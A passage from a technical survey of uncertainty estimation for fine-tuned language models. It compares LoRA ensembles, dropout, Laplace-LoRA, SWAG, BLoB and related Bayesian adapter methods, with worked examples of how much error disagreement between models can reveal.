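*ST-LoRA* (2026), which segments agricultural images with adapters from a single training run, found that whether the adapters are more diverse than fully fine-tuned models depends on the training settings. The adapters were less diverse with a basic set-up, but they had higher mutual information than the fully fine-tuned models once training included a learning-rate schedule and altered copies of the images. Neither comparison used language models.

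Freezing the base model also seems to help. When Mühlematter and colleagues trained the shared weights along with the adapters on a large set of wildlife photographs, accuracy fell from 49.3% to 44.0%. They suspect that the shared weights absorbed the adapters' changes, making the members nearly identical.

### Several output layers, or one model with dropout

An ensemble takes much less compute to run if its members differ only in their output layer, because the model processes the question once and each output layer turns the result into its own set of probabilities. Wang and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning only the part of LLaMA-13b's last layer that scores the answer options. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 52%, compared with 83% for the LoRA ensemble, probably because such a small part of the model can't learn the task.

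The members of such an ensemble also tend to make similar predictions. Training one linear layer on fixed inputs is a convex problem, so different starting points and data orders lead to much the same solution. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues expect bagging to help in this case. *POETS* (2026) uses a close relative of bagging for an ensemble of last-layer adapters. For each member, every training sample gets a random weight that averages 1 and is zero 37% of the time. These random weights were essential for keeping the members diverse, and raising the adapters' rank from 16 to 256 increased diversity further.

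When a task needs a new output layer, that layer starts with random weights. Reward models need one because a pretrained language model has no output for a preference score. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes one design that puts several small networks on top of a shared model, and another that gives each LoRA adapter its own new output layer.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, and developers normally disable it after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so repeated runs on the same question give different answers. Wang and colleagues applied it to the inputs of a single adapter. With five runs, it did only slightly better than an ordinary single model, while five separately trained adapters did much better.

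Lakshminarayanan and colleagues find it more natural to see dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights than to treat these runs as samples from a posterior. They point out that a posterior has to depend on the training data, whereas developers often set the dropout rate by hand. A rate of 10% switches off the same share of units after a hundred training examples as after a million. Dropout saves training and storage but still needs a full pass for each sample, unless it is applied only just before the output layer. *RewardUQ* describes a method that does this, so the rest of the model runs only once.

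### Designs that push the members apart

Chance determines how separately trained ensemble members differ. Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026) note in *Soft Specialists* that training members separately does not coordinate them as samples from a posterior. Several recent methods try to control how the members differ.

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) varies the training recipe. Its five adapters change different matrices, have ranks from 4 to 16 and learning rates that differ by a factor of five, and each trains on its own resample of the data. This is meant to show how much an answer depends on choices that the data can't settle. But members may also disagree because one recipe worked less well than another.

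Another approach trains all the members together and adds a force that repels them from each other. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes an earlier method of this type, Bella, which needs a forward and a backward pass for every member at each step. Tran, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning on the Stiefel Manifold*, use the same principle, known as Stein variational gradient descent, with four adapters on Llama2-7B. They also constrain each adapter so that its directions stay at right angles and none of its rank goes to waste. Without that constraint, each step moves adapter $\theta_j$ in the direction

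$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} k(\theta_i, \theta_j)\left[-\beta\,\nabla L(\theta_i) + \frac{2}{h}(\theta_j - \theta_i)\right], \qquad k(\theta_i,\theta_j) = e^{-\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert^2/h}$$

where $L$ is the training loss. The term with $\nabla L$ lowers the loss, using the gradients of nearby members as well as the adapter's own. The term with $\theta_j - \theta_i$ pushes the adapter away from the others, most strongly from those within a moderate distance that $h$ sets. The constant $\beta$ fixes the balance between the two, so the amount of spread depends partly on a choice by the developer.

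Tran and colleagues' repulsive ensemble was better calibrated than a plain LoRA ensemble on all six question sets they used for both training and testing, but they did not test whether its members disagreed more where they lacked knowledge. The repulsion acts on weights, and models with different weights can still give the same answers. Mühlematter and colleagues found a similar limit when they enlarged the random starting values of their adapters. Moderate increases improved accuracy and NLL, but with further increases the adapters' average dissimilarity almost tripled, from 0.18 to 0.51, while NLL stayed at about 0.34.

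Cordero-Encinar and colleagues let the members specialise instead. When a training example comes up, member $m$ receives a share of the learning signal equal to

$$w_m = \frac{p_m^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j} p_j^{\alpha}}$$

where $p_m$ is the probability it already gives to the correct answer. At $\alpha = 0$ all members learn equally from every example. At $\alpha = 0.8$, if one of two members gives the correct answer 90% and the other gives it 10%, the better one receives 85% of the signal. The weaker one gets little correction and is free to become good at something else.

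Cordero-Encinar and colleagues tested this by training ten adapters on each of three models with preference tuning, then giving them requests that a model might or might not refuse. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.8 roughly doubled the variance between members' refusal rates on borderline requests in all three models, but barely changed it on clearly harmful ones. The disagreement therefore grew mainly where the right behaviour is contested, and they call it epistemic. But if people differ about whether a model should refuse, more data would not settle the question, and at least part of the disagreement between members is aleatoric.

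## Bayesian approximations over the adapter weights

A Bayesian approximation describes a whole distribution of adapters that fit the fine-tuning data, so developers can draw as many samples as their compute allows, whereas an ensemble contains only the few adapters its training runs produced. Most Bayesian approximations need only one fine-tuning run. They differ in which part of the adapter they make random and in how they set the amount of randomness. The amount of randomness matters most for epistemic uncertainty, because it should shrink as relevant data accumulate.

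### The posterior over adapters

Let $\theta$ stand for all the entries of $A$ and $B$ in every adapted layer, and $D$ for the fine-tuning data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(D \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

The prior $p(\theta)$ describes how plausible each adapter is before fine-tuning. The likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability the model gives to all the training answers with adapter $\theta$. An adapter has a high posterior probability if it was plausible beforehand and fits the answers well.

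To answer a new question $x$, the ideal Bayesian model would average the predictions of all possible adapters, weighting each by its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, W_0, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, W_0, \theta_n)$$

This is the Bayesian model average. The sum on the right approximates it with $N$ sampled adapters $\theta_n$.

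Neither integral has an exact solution, because the weights act through many nonlinear layers. Brute force is also infeasible, because a rank-8 adapter for Llama2-7B has roughly 6 million parameters, and trying ten values of each would mean testing $10^{6{,}000{,}000}$ adapters.

In principle, Markov chain Monte Carlo could sample from the posterior without computing the integrals. It moves through possible weights, spending more time where the posterior probability is higher. In *C-LoRA*, Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues (2025) consider this too much computation for millions of adapter weights. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies fine-tuning with a Langevin chain, a version that adds random noise to gradient steps. Most methods instead replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually a Gaussian, fitted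 during or after fine-tuning.

### Laplace-LoRA

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues introduced Laplace-LoRA in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*. The method leaves ordinary fine-tuning unchanged, then measures how quickly the fit worsens as the adapter weights move away from their trained values. The more slowly the fit worsens as a weight changes, the less precisely the data have determined that weight, and the wider its range of plausible values.

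The derivation starts with a Gaussian prior in which every weight has mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the prior precision. Choosing a high $\lambda$ amounts to assuming that fine-tuning should change the model little.

The trained weights $\hat\theta$ are meant to maximise the log of the posterior's numerator:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \log p(D \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta)$$

With a Gaussian prior, $\log p(\theta)$ equals $-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ plus a constant, so it acts as weight decay. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned without weight decay and chose $\lambda$ afterwards, so their trained weights are not exactly at the maximum of the posterior.

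A second-order Taylor expansion replaces $\mathcal{L}$ with a parabola around $\hat\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\hat\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H\,(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

$H$ is minus the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}$ at $\hat\theta$, so it measures curvature. The expansion has no first-order term because the slope is zero at a maximum. The exponential of this quadratic is, up to a constant factor, a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$.

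The prior contributes $\lambda I$ to $H$. The rest comes from the likelihood, whose exact second derivatives can imply negative variances if training stopped away from a true maximum. Laplace-LoRA therefore uses the Fisher matrix $F$, which avoids this problem:

$$F = \sum_{n} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x_n, \hat\theta)}\!\left[g_n(y)\,g_n(y)^\top\right], \qquad g_n(y) = \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x_n, \hat\theta)$$

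$$\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The sum is over the training questions, and the expectation is over the model's own predicted answers. Each question can only add to $F$, so more data make the posterior narrower.

### From curvature to variance

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and its score for "yes" over "no" is $\theta x$, where $x$ is a feature of the question. It trains on 20 questions with $x = 1$, and 19 of the answers are "yes". Without weight decay, training ends at $\hat\theta = \ln 19 = 2.94$, which gives "yes" a probability of 95% when $x = 1$.

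The Fisher matrix here is a single number. Each question adds $x^2 p(1-p) = 0.0475$ to it, so the total for the 20 questions is 0.95. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the posterior variance is 1/(0.95 + 0.1) = 0.95. If there were 200 questions and the answer to 190 of them were "yes", the trained weight would be the same but the variance would fall to 0.10, as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty should when there is more data.

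Curvature also depends on how long training lasts. Suppose all 20 answers are "yes", so the loss keeps falling as $\theta$ grows. If training stops at $\hat\theta = 3$, the variance is 1.0. If it continues to $\hat\theta = 6$, the model's confidence rises to 99.8%, the loss becomes much flatter and the variance rises to 6.7. This extra variance helps Laplace-LoRA correct the overconfidence caused by long training. But the data are the same in both cases, so the posterior's width doesn't depend only on how much the model has left to learn.

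### Making the calculation fit in memory

For 6 million parameters, $F$ would have 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues keep only one block for each adapter matrix, which ignores correlations between layers and between $A$ and $B$. An $A$ matrix of width 4,096 and rank 8 has 32,768 entries, so its block still has more than a billion.

They shrink each block with a Kronecker factorisation, known as K-FAC. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes it as a product of two smaller matrices, one for a layer's inputs and one for its outputs:

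$$F_\ell \approx N\,\overline{a a^\top} \otimes \overline{g g^\top}$$

In this formula, $N$ is the number of training questions, $a$ is the layer's input, $g$ is the gradient at its output, and the bars denote averages. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. For the same $A$, the factors are a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an 8 by 8 matrix.

The larger factor still has as many entries as the frozen weight matrix, which would cancel the memory savings of using an adapter. Yang and colleagues therefore approximate it by a narrow matrix times its own transpose, building up the narrow matrix as the data come in. They also tried keeping only the diagonal of $F$, which ignores all correlations between weights, but this didn't consistently improve calibration. Dubovik and colleagues instead put a small $r \times r$ matrix between $B$ and $A$ and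 apply the Laplace approximation to that matrix alone, which has 64 entries per layer at rank 8.

### From weights to predictions

Laplace-LoRA could sample weights and run the model with each sample, but earlier work had usually found it more accurate to treat the model as linear around its trained weights. The output scores $f$ are then approximately

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\hat\theta) + J(x)(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

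where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights. A linear function of a Gaussian is also Gaussian, so the scores have the distribution

$$f(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(f(x;\hat\theta),\; J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top\right)$$

The mean is the ordinary fine-tuned model's set of scores. The covariance is large when the answer depends on weights that the training data left uncertain.

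Laplace-LoRA predicts by drawing sets of scores from this Gaussian, converting each set into probabilities and averaging the results. Drawing the scores takes little compute because the model doesn't have to run again, but computing $J(x)$ requires backpropagation for every new question. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) uses the same kind of draws to calculate mutual information, so the method can measure disagreement between draws as well as correct the model's confidence.

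To show the difference, suppose we add a second feature to the one-parameter example, and this feature is absent from all 20 training questions. Its weight stays at 0, and the data add no curvature for that weight, so the weight's variance remains the prior variance of 1/0.1 = 10. The table compares a new question that has only the first feature with one that has both. Each feature has the value 1 when present.

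| Features in the question | Trained model's prediction | Variance of the score | Averaged prediction | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 95% | 0.95 | 93% | 0.04 |
| Both | 95% | 10.95 | 78% | 0.39 |

The trained model gives both questions the same confidence, but the Laplace approximation distinguishes between them. Training on more questions of the familiar kind would reduce the disagreement in the first row to almost nothing and barely change it in the second.

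The size of the effect depends heavily on the prior. With $\lambda = 1$, the averaged prediction for the unfamiliar question would be 92%, not 78%. Yang and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by maximising an approximation to the evidence, the denominator of Bayes' rule. *Prior Predictive Matching* gives it, up to a constant, as

$$\log p(D \mid \hat\theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log\det(F+\lambda I) - P\log\lambda + \lambda\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2\right)$$

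with $P$ the number of adapter parameters. The last term counts against a high $\lambda$ when the trained weights are far from zero. The other two terms inside the bracket count against a low $\lambda$, which spreads the prior over many adapters that fit badly. The calculation uses only the training data, so it doesn't need a separate validation set.

In the example, the evidence is highest near $\lambda = 0.1$, but that value is determined entirely by the weight on the familiar feature. The training data contain no information about the likely size of the other weight, and the method gives both weights the same prior variance by assumption.

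### Two methods that avoid the curvature calculation

Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, estimate the distribution from the path that the weights take during training. Their method, SWAG, keeps the learning rate constant so that the adapter keeps moving around a good solution. It records the weights $w_i$ about once per pass over the data and calculates their mean:

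$$\bar w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i$$

The posterior is a Gaussian centered on $\bar w$. Half of its covariance comes from the variance of each weight along the path. The other half comes from the last $K$ recorded deviations from the running mean, which capture some correlations between weights. Onal and colleagues sample 15 adapters for each prediction.

The recorded weights differ because each training step uses a small, noisy batch of examples. A higher learning rate makes them move further apart, so the spread depends partly on the optimiser's settings. Onal and colleagues also add a setting that scales the sampled noise, which lets developers trade accuracy against calibration. Neither setting measures epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) showed that very different weights can give similar predictions.

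Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, start with any finished adapter and add as much noise as it can tolerate. They first rewrite the adapter, without changing the product $BA$, so that the columns of $B$ are at right angles to each other and have lengths $d_1, \dots, d_r$. Each entry in row $i$ of $A$ then gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation

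$$\Omega_i = \frac{\sigma}{d_i}$$

Multiplying by $B$ cancels the division by the column lengths $d_i$, so the noise in the full weight matrix has the same size $\sigma$ in all $r$ directions that the adapter uses. For example, if $\sigma$ is 0.01 and two columns of $B$ have lengths 2 and 0.5, the matching rows of $A$ get noise of 0.005 and 0.02, and each contributes noise of 0.01 to the full matrix.

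One value of $\sigma$ applies to the whole model. A binary search finds the largest value that keeps the change in loss on a reference dataset within a chosen tolerance. Shi and colleagues usually use the original training data as the reference dataset and allow NLL to change by 0.3%. The search needs no gradients, and it can work without labels by treating the adapter's own answers as correct. Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, maximising the noise this way is equivalent to a form of variational inference, the approach used by the methods that fit the distribution during training.

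The tolerance limits the change in average loss, so the variance it allows can stay the same as training data accumulate, even though epistemic uncertainty should fall. In the one-parameter example, a 0.3% tolerance allows a variance of about 0.025 with either 20 or 200 training questions, while the Laplace variance would fall from 0.95 to 0.10. Training-Free Bayesianization can still give a higher disagreement score to questions whose answers are sensitive to the noise, but the size of the score depends on the tolerance and doesn't automatically shrink with more data.

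### BLoB: learning the noise during fine-tuning

Methods that fit the posterior after training inherit whatever solution the training found. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, argue that this separation leads to a worse approximation, and train the weights and their uncertainty together. During training, the adapted weight matrix is

$$W = W_0 + B(M + S \odot E)$$

where $M$ contains the means of the entries of $A$, $S$ their standard deviations, and $E$ fresh random numbers from a standard Gaussian. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Ordinary gradient descent can train $B$, $M$ and $S$ because all the randomness is in $E$.

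Only $A$ is random, because LoRA starts with $B$ at zero, and adding noise to $B$ as well would make the model's outputs fluctuate sharply early in training unless that noise began very small. Learning a single value for each entry of $B$, rather than a distribution, also halves the extra memory. The noise in the full weight matrix $W$ is still correlated, because each random entry of $A$ affects a whole column of $W$ through $B$.

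BLoB uses variational inference. It chooses a simple family of distributions $q$ and looks for the member closest to the true posterior. Measuring that distance directly would require the intractable denominator of Bayes' rule, but the denominator doesn't depend on $q$, so minimising the following objective gives the same result:

$$\mathcal{F} = -\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid W)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$$

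The first term is the expected loss on the training answers with noisy weights. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which penalises $q$ for moving away from the prior $p$. With a prior variance of $\sigma_p^2$ for each entry of $A$, the penalty is, up to a constant,

$$\sum_{i,j}\left[\frac{M_{ij}^2 + S_{ij}^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \log S_{ij}\right]$$

The logarithm stops the noise from shrinking to zero, while the expected loss limits noise that would damage the predictions.

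For one weight $\theta$ with standard deviation $s$, the balance is easy to work out. If the training loss has curvature $h$, noise raises the expected loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}hs^2$. Adding the penalty and minimising over $s$ gives

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{h + 1/\sigma_p^2}$$

This is the Laplace formula again, with $1/\sigma_p^2$ in place of $\lambda$. A weight that the data don't constrain keeps its prior variance, and a well-determined weight gets a much smaller one. The methods can still produce quite different adapters, because the noise BLoB adds during training also affects where the mean weights end up.

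Wang, Shi and colleagues draw one noise sample per training step, with random sign changes so that the examples in a batch don't all receive the same noise. They average ten samples for each prediction. They also change the weight of the KL penalty during training, so the final widths don't follow strictly from the stated prior.

BLoB improved calibration over ordinary fine-tuning on most of the datasets tested, even when it used only the mean weights $M$. So part of its benefit comes from noise during training acting as regularisation, not from disagreement between its samples.

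### Putting the randomness in fewer numbers

BLoB needs an extra standard deviation for every entry of $A$, which makes about 40% more trainable parameters than an ordinary adapter. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, reduce this cost with ScalaBL, which places a short random vector between $B$ and $A$:

$$W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(m + s \odot \epsilon)\,A$$

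The vectors $m$ and $s$ each have $r$ entries, so ScalaBL adds $2r$ parameters per layer, or 16 at rank 8. At the same rank, BLoB adds 28,672 parameters to a layer of width 3,584. ScalaBL adds only about 1,000 parameters to a whole 7-billion-parameter model, and Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues used it on a model with 32 billion.

An adapter of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ simple components, and ScalaBL's noise makes each one stronger or weaker. Every sample uses the same components, so the method can represent uncertainty about how much of each to use but not about whether training found the right ones.

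*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) also describes uncertainty through the components, but applies the noise to the individual entries of both $A$ and $B$. The noise in each entry is proportional to the entry's size, and the ratio is the same for all entries in a component.

DALorRA, from Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, turns components on or off instead of scaling them:

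$$W = W_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{r} z_j\,b_j a_j$$

Here $b_j$ is a column of $B$, $a_j$ is a row of $A$, and the switch $z_j$ is 1 or 0. Each switch has its own learned probability of being 1, which adds $r$ parameters per layer. At rank 8, one layer has 256 possible combinations of switch values. During training, the switches take values between 0 and 1 so that gradients can pass through them, and a KL penalty keeps their probabilities close to a chosen prior.

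DALorRA resembles Monte Carlo dropout, except that the data help determine the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues average the predictions of ten sampled sets of switches.

### More flexible distributions

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both adapter matrices, $A$ and $B$, random and allows their distribution to be more complicated than a Gaussian. The method gives each one a small random matrix, called an inducing matrix. It generates this matrix by passing Gaussian noise through a normalising flow, a learned reversible function that can change the Gaussian into other distributions. It then uses learned projections to expand the result to the size of the adapter matrix, and adds more Gaussian noise.

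This adds about 420,000 parameters in all. If the small matrices become fixed and the added noise shrinks to zero, the method reduces to an ordinary LoRA adapter. Lin and colleagues also train with label smoothing, which can lower confidence without any Bayesian approximation, so the flexible posterior may not explain all of the improvement in calibration.

### Noise that depends on the question

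In all the methods so far, the distribution over weights is the same for every question. *C-LoRA* gives each question its own distribution. The adapted weights are

$$W = W_0 + B E_x A$$

where $E_x$ is a random $r \times r$ matrix. In each layer, a small neural network reads the layer's input after $A$ has compressed it to $r$ numbers. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of $E_x$. At rank 8, with the 64 hidden units that Rahmati and colleagues used, this network has roughly 9,000 parameters.

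Rahmati and colleagues state that *C-LoRA* models only aleatoric uncertainty. A developer could also model epistemic uncertainty by putting a distribution over the weights of the small network, or over $A$ or $B$.

BLoB's training objective has one KL penalty for the whole dataset, so as the dataset grows, the data outweigh the prior and the distribution narrows. *C-LoRA* has a separate penalty for each example. The total penalty therefore grows along with the data, and there is no general reason for the noise to shrink. Mutual information can still be computed from *C-LoRA*'s samples, but it would be a mistake to read the result as epistemic uncertainty.

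*BaLoRA* also adjusts the noise to the input, but uses a simpler rule. Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, give each entry $A_{ij}$ a variance of

$$\alpha(x)\,A_{ij}^2$$

where a small network computes the single number $\alpha(x)$ from the input. Larger weights therefore get more noise. The method can draw an exact sample of a layer's output by adding just $r$ random numbers before multiplying by $B$, which avoids sampling the whole matrix. Developers who don't need an uncertainty estimate can switch off the noise and merge the adapter into the pretrained weights.

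For a given $\alpha(x)$, inputs that strongly activate the entries of $A$ receive the most noise. An unfamiliar question that hardly activates them would receive little noise unless the small network happened to compensate. Coscia and colleagues suggest that $\alpha(x)$ can learn to identify ambiguous inputs. That would be useful, but ambiguity is a source of aleatoric uncertainty.

*BaRA* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to represent epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with separate random variables. The variables associated with epistemic uncertainty belong to a layer and are shared by all questions, while those associated with aleatoric uncertainty depend on the input. The priors push many of these variables towards zero, so the model uses only some of its components for a given question. This is a clearer design than using one source of noise for both, but it doesn't guarantee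 that training will separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

The table summarises the main methods. "Passes" means full runs of the model for one question, using typical numbers of samples.

| Method | What is random | When it is fitted | Extra parameters | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | All entries of $A$ and $B$ | After training | None trained, but stores curvature matrices | 1, plus backpropagation |
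| Training-Free Bayesianization | $A$, with one noise scale | After training | 1 noise scale | 10 |
| SWAG | All entries of $A$ and $B$ | From weights saved along the training path | A variance and $K$ deviations per weight | 15 |
| BLoB | All entries of $A$ | During training | About 40% more than LoRA | 10 |
| ScalaBL | $r$ strengths per layer | During training | $2r$ per layer | 10 |
| DALorRA | $r$ switches per layer | During training | $r$ per layer | 10 |
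| Bayesian-LoRA | $A$ and $B$, through small matrices | During training | About 420,000 in all | One per sample |
| C-LoRA | An $r \times r$ matrix for each input | During training | A small network per layer | 10 |
| BaLoRA | $A$, with noise scaled by the input | During training | Small networks | 1 without noise, or one per sample |

### Assumptions behind the approximations

All these methods treat the pretrained weights $W_0$ as known, so the posterior covers only what fine-tuning adds to them. This makes the calculation manageable, but samples from the posterior leave out any uncertainty about what the model should have learned in pretraining.

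The methods also depend on a prior, or on a setting that has a similar effect. Laplace-LoRA can choose its prior precision from the model evidence, while the developer sets BLoB's prior variance. *BaLoRA* makes the prior variance of each weight proportional to the square of its trained value, so the prior changes during training. In Training-Free Bayesianization, the tolerance largely controls the amount of noise. None of these choices is based on direct knowledge of which adapters are likely to work on a new task.

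Most of the methods describe a simple distribution around one trained solution. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* notes that the Laplace approximation is accurate close to the trained weights but can be poor where curvature is high. The normalising flow in *Bayesian-LoRA* can represent a more complicated distribution, but it still has to find other good solutions during a single training run.

The true posterior over $A$ and $B$ has more than one peak. For example, reversing the signs of both matrices leaves $BA$ unchanged. Missing that peak is harmless because both adapters make the same predictions, but it is more serious to miss a solution that fits the training data equally well and answers new questions differently. Onal and colleagues address this with MultiSWAG, which fits a separate SWAG distribution around each of five independently trained adapters. This can cover several solutions,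 but it requires five fine-tuning runs instead of one.

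## What disagreement between models can and cannot show in theory

Drawing more samples, or fitting several solutions as MultiSWAG does, captures more of the variation in the predictions, but it can't expose a mistake that all the predictions share. When two members of the hospital's ensemble both gave 95% to the wrong answer, their disagreement was zero. A short identity shows how much error an ensemble can miss in this way.

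### Visible and invisible error

Let $p$ be the true distribution of answers to a question and $q$ a model's prediction. The model's expected loss on that question is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\ln q(y) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is the lowest loss any predictor could reach. The KL divergence is the model's reducible loss, which is zero only if $q$ equals $p$. Logarithms are natural, so both quantities are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

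Now take an ensemble with members $q_1, \dots, q_S$ and a pooled prediction $\bar q$. Adding and subtracting the pool's reducible loss gives

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q_s) = \underbrace{\left[\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q_s) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, \bar q)\right]}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, \bar q)}_{\text{reducible loss of the pool}}$$

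*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits the error into a visible part, the spread, and an invisible part, the pool's reducible loss. The spread is how much pooling reduces the loss. If every member made the pooled prediction, the spread would be zero and the invisible part would stay the same, so differences between members carry no information about the invisible part. This split follows from algebra and holds for any ensemble, however its members were trained, and for samples from a posterior.

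Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.8, and two ensemble members give it 0.3 and 0.2. Their divergences from the truth are 0.534 and 0.832 nats, or 0.683 on average. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.25, which is still 0.666 nats from the truth. Averaging therefore removes only 0.017 nats of error, and the members' disagreement does not reveal the remaining 97.5% or so. The table compares this case with one where the same two members happen to be nearly right, with all losses in nats.

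| True probability | Members' average reducible loss | Spread | Reducible loss of the pool | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.683 | 0.017 | 0.666 | 0.007 |
| 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.007 |

The members' error is about a hundred times larger in the first row, but the mutual information is the same in both rows because it is calculated only from the members' predictions.

The spread does differ between the rows, so with averaged probabilities nobody can calculate it without knowing the correct answer. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore prefer geometric pooling, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities and rescales the result to add up to 1. The spread then equals the average divergence from the pool to its members, which can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. In the example it is 0.007 nats whatever the correct answer is. This is almost the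 same as the mutual information, as is usual when the members' predictions are close together.

Reversing the direction of the divergence leads to the same conclusion. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) draw answers from the members' predictions and score each answer by the probability that the true distribution gives it. They prove that the average loss is the sum of the mutual information, the members' mean entropy, and the divergence of the pool from the truth. That divergence is 0.701 nats in the first row of the table. The first two terms can be computed from the predictions alone, but the divergence also requires the true distribution, which is unknown.

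The reducible loss of a miscalibrated model includes its calibration error, so for fine-tuned models reducible loss is also not quite the same as missing knowledge. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues equate the two only for calibrated models. On the radiology questions, temperature scaling lowered the fine-tuned model's NLL by 0.71 nats. This scaling is reversible, so it neither adds nor removes information about the answer, and the whole drop must have been calibration error. Any comparison of disagreement with a fine-tuned model's reducible loss should correct the model's calibration first.

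### The sources of error that each method samples

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman give two reasons for their advice to read epistemic estimates as lower bounds. Current methods omit bias, the error that remains after averaging over everything that could have varied in training, and they capture only part of the variance. Jiménez and colleagues distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty. The table gives a fine-tuning example of each, and its last column applies the distinction to adapter methods.

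| Source | Example in fine-tuning | Methods that sample it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | No adapter of rank 8 can produce the true probabilities | None |
| Estimation bias | Weight decay pulls every run towards the pretrained model | None |
| Data uncertainty | A different sample of 1,000 questions would have led to a different adapter | Bagging and posterior approximations, in part |
| Training randomness | A different seed or data order would have led to a different adapter | Ensembles, and SWAG in part |
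| Distribution shift | New scans come from a different machine | None directly |

Monte Carlo dropout does not fit any of these rows well, because its variation comes from a dropout rate that the developer chose. No method samples the new conditions after a distribution shift, but disagreement can still rise on unfamiliar inputs if the members extrapolate differently.

The argument about bias starts from a standard decomposition. Imagine repeating the whole process with every dataset and seed that could have occurred. If $\hat p$ is the resulting prediction, $\bar p$ its centre and $D$ the divergence that belongs to the loss, then

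$$\text{expected loss} = H(p) + D(p, \bar p) + \mathbb{E}\,D(\bar p, \hat p)$$

The middle term is the bias. It corresponds to the part of an ensemble's error that disagreement between its members does not reveal, and an estimate based on variation leaves it out.

In regression, a model's bias is also counted as aleatoric uncertainty. A network that predicts both a value and its noise learns a noise variance equal to the true variance plus the squared error of its predicted value. If the true variance is 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.5, the learned variance is 0.26. Jiménez and colleagues show this with a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. A deep ensemble failed to fit the oscillations, and its estimates on the left were high for aleatoric uncertainty and low for epistemic uncertainty, when the reverse was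 true.

In classification, the bias can be missing from both the aleatoric and the epistemic estimates. Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and two ensemble members predict 0.3 and 0.2. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty is 0.556 nats, slightly above the true value of 0.500. But the estimated total uncertainty is only 0.562 nats, while the expected loss of the averaged prediction is 1.167 nats.

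How serious this is depends partly on approximation error. *JUCAL* (2026) accepts that ensembles count this error as aleatoric, but argues that the inconsistency disappears when models are expressive enough. Jiménez and colleagues agree that approximation error vanishes for networks that can represent any function, but they give more weight to estimation bias, which remains because training uses limited data and regularisation. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that limited capacity still matters for large language models, because their loss keeps falling as they grow. Fine-tuning probably makes it harder to defend the view that approximation error disappears, since training an adapter can produce far fewer functions than training the full network.

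The argument about variance uses the law of total variance. With $D_N$ for the dataset and $\gamma$ for the random choices in training,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y) = \mathbb{E}_{D_N}\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\hat y \mid D_N)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_{D_N}\!\left(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat y \mid D_N]\right)$$

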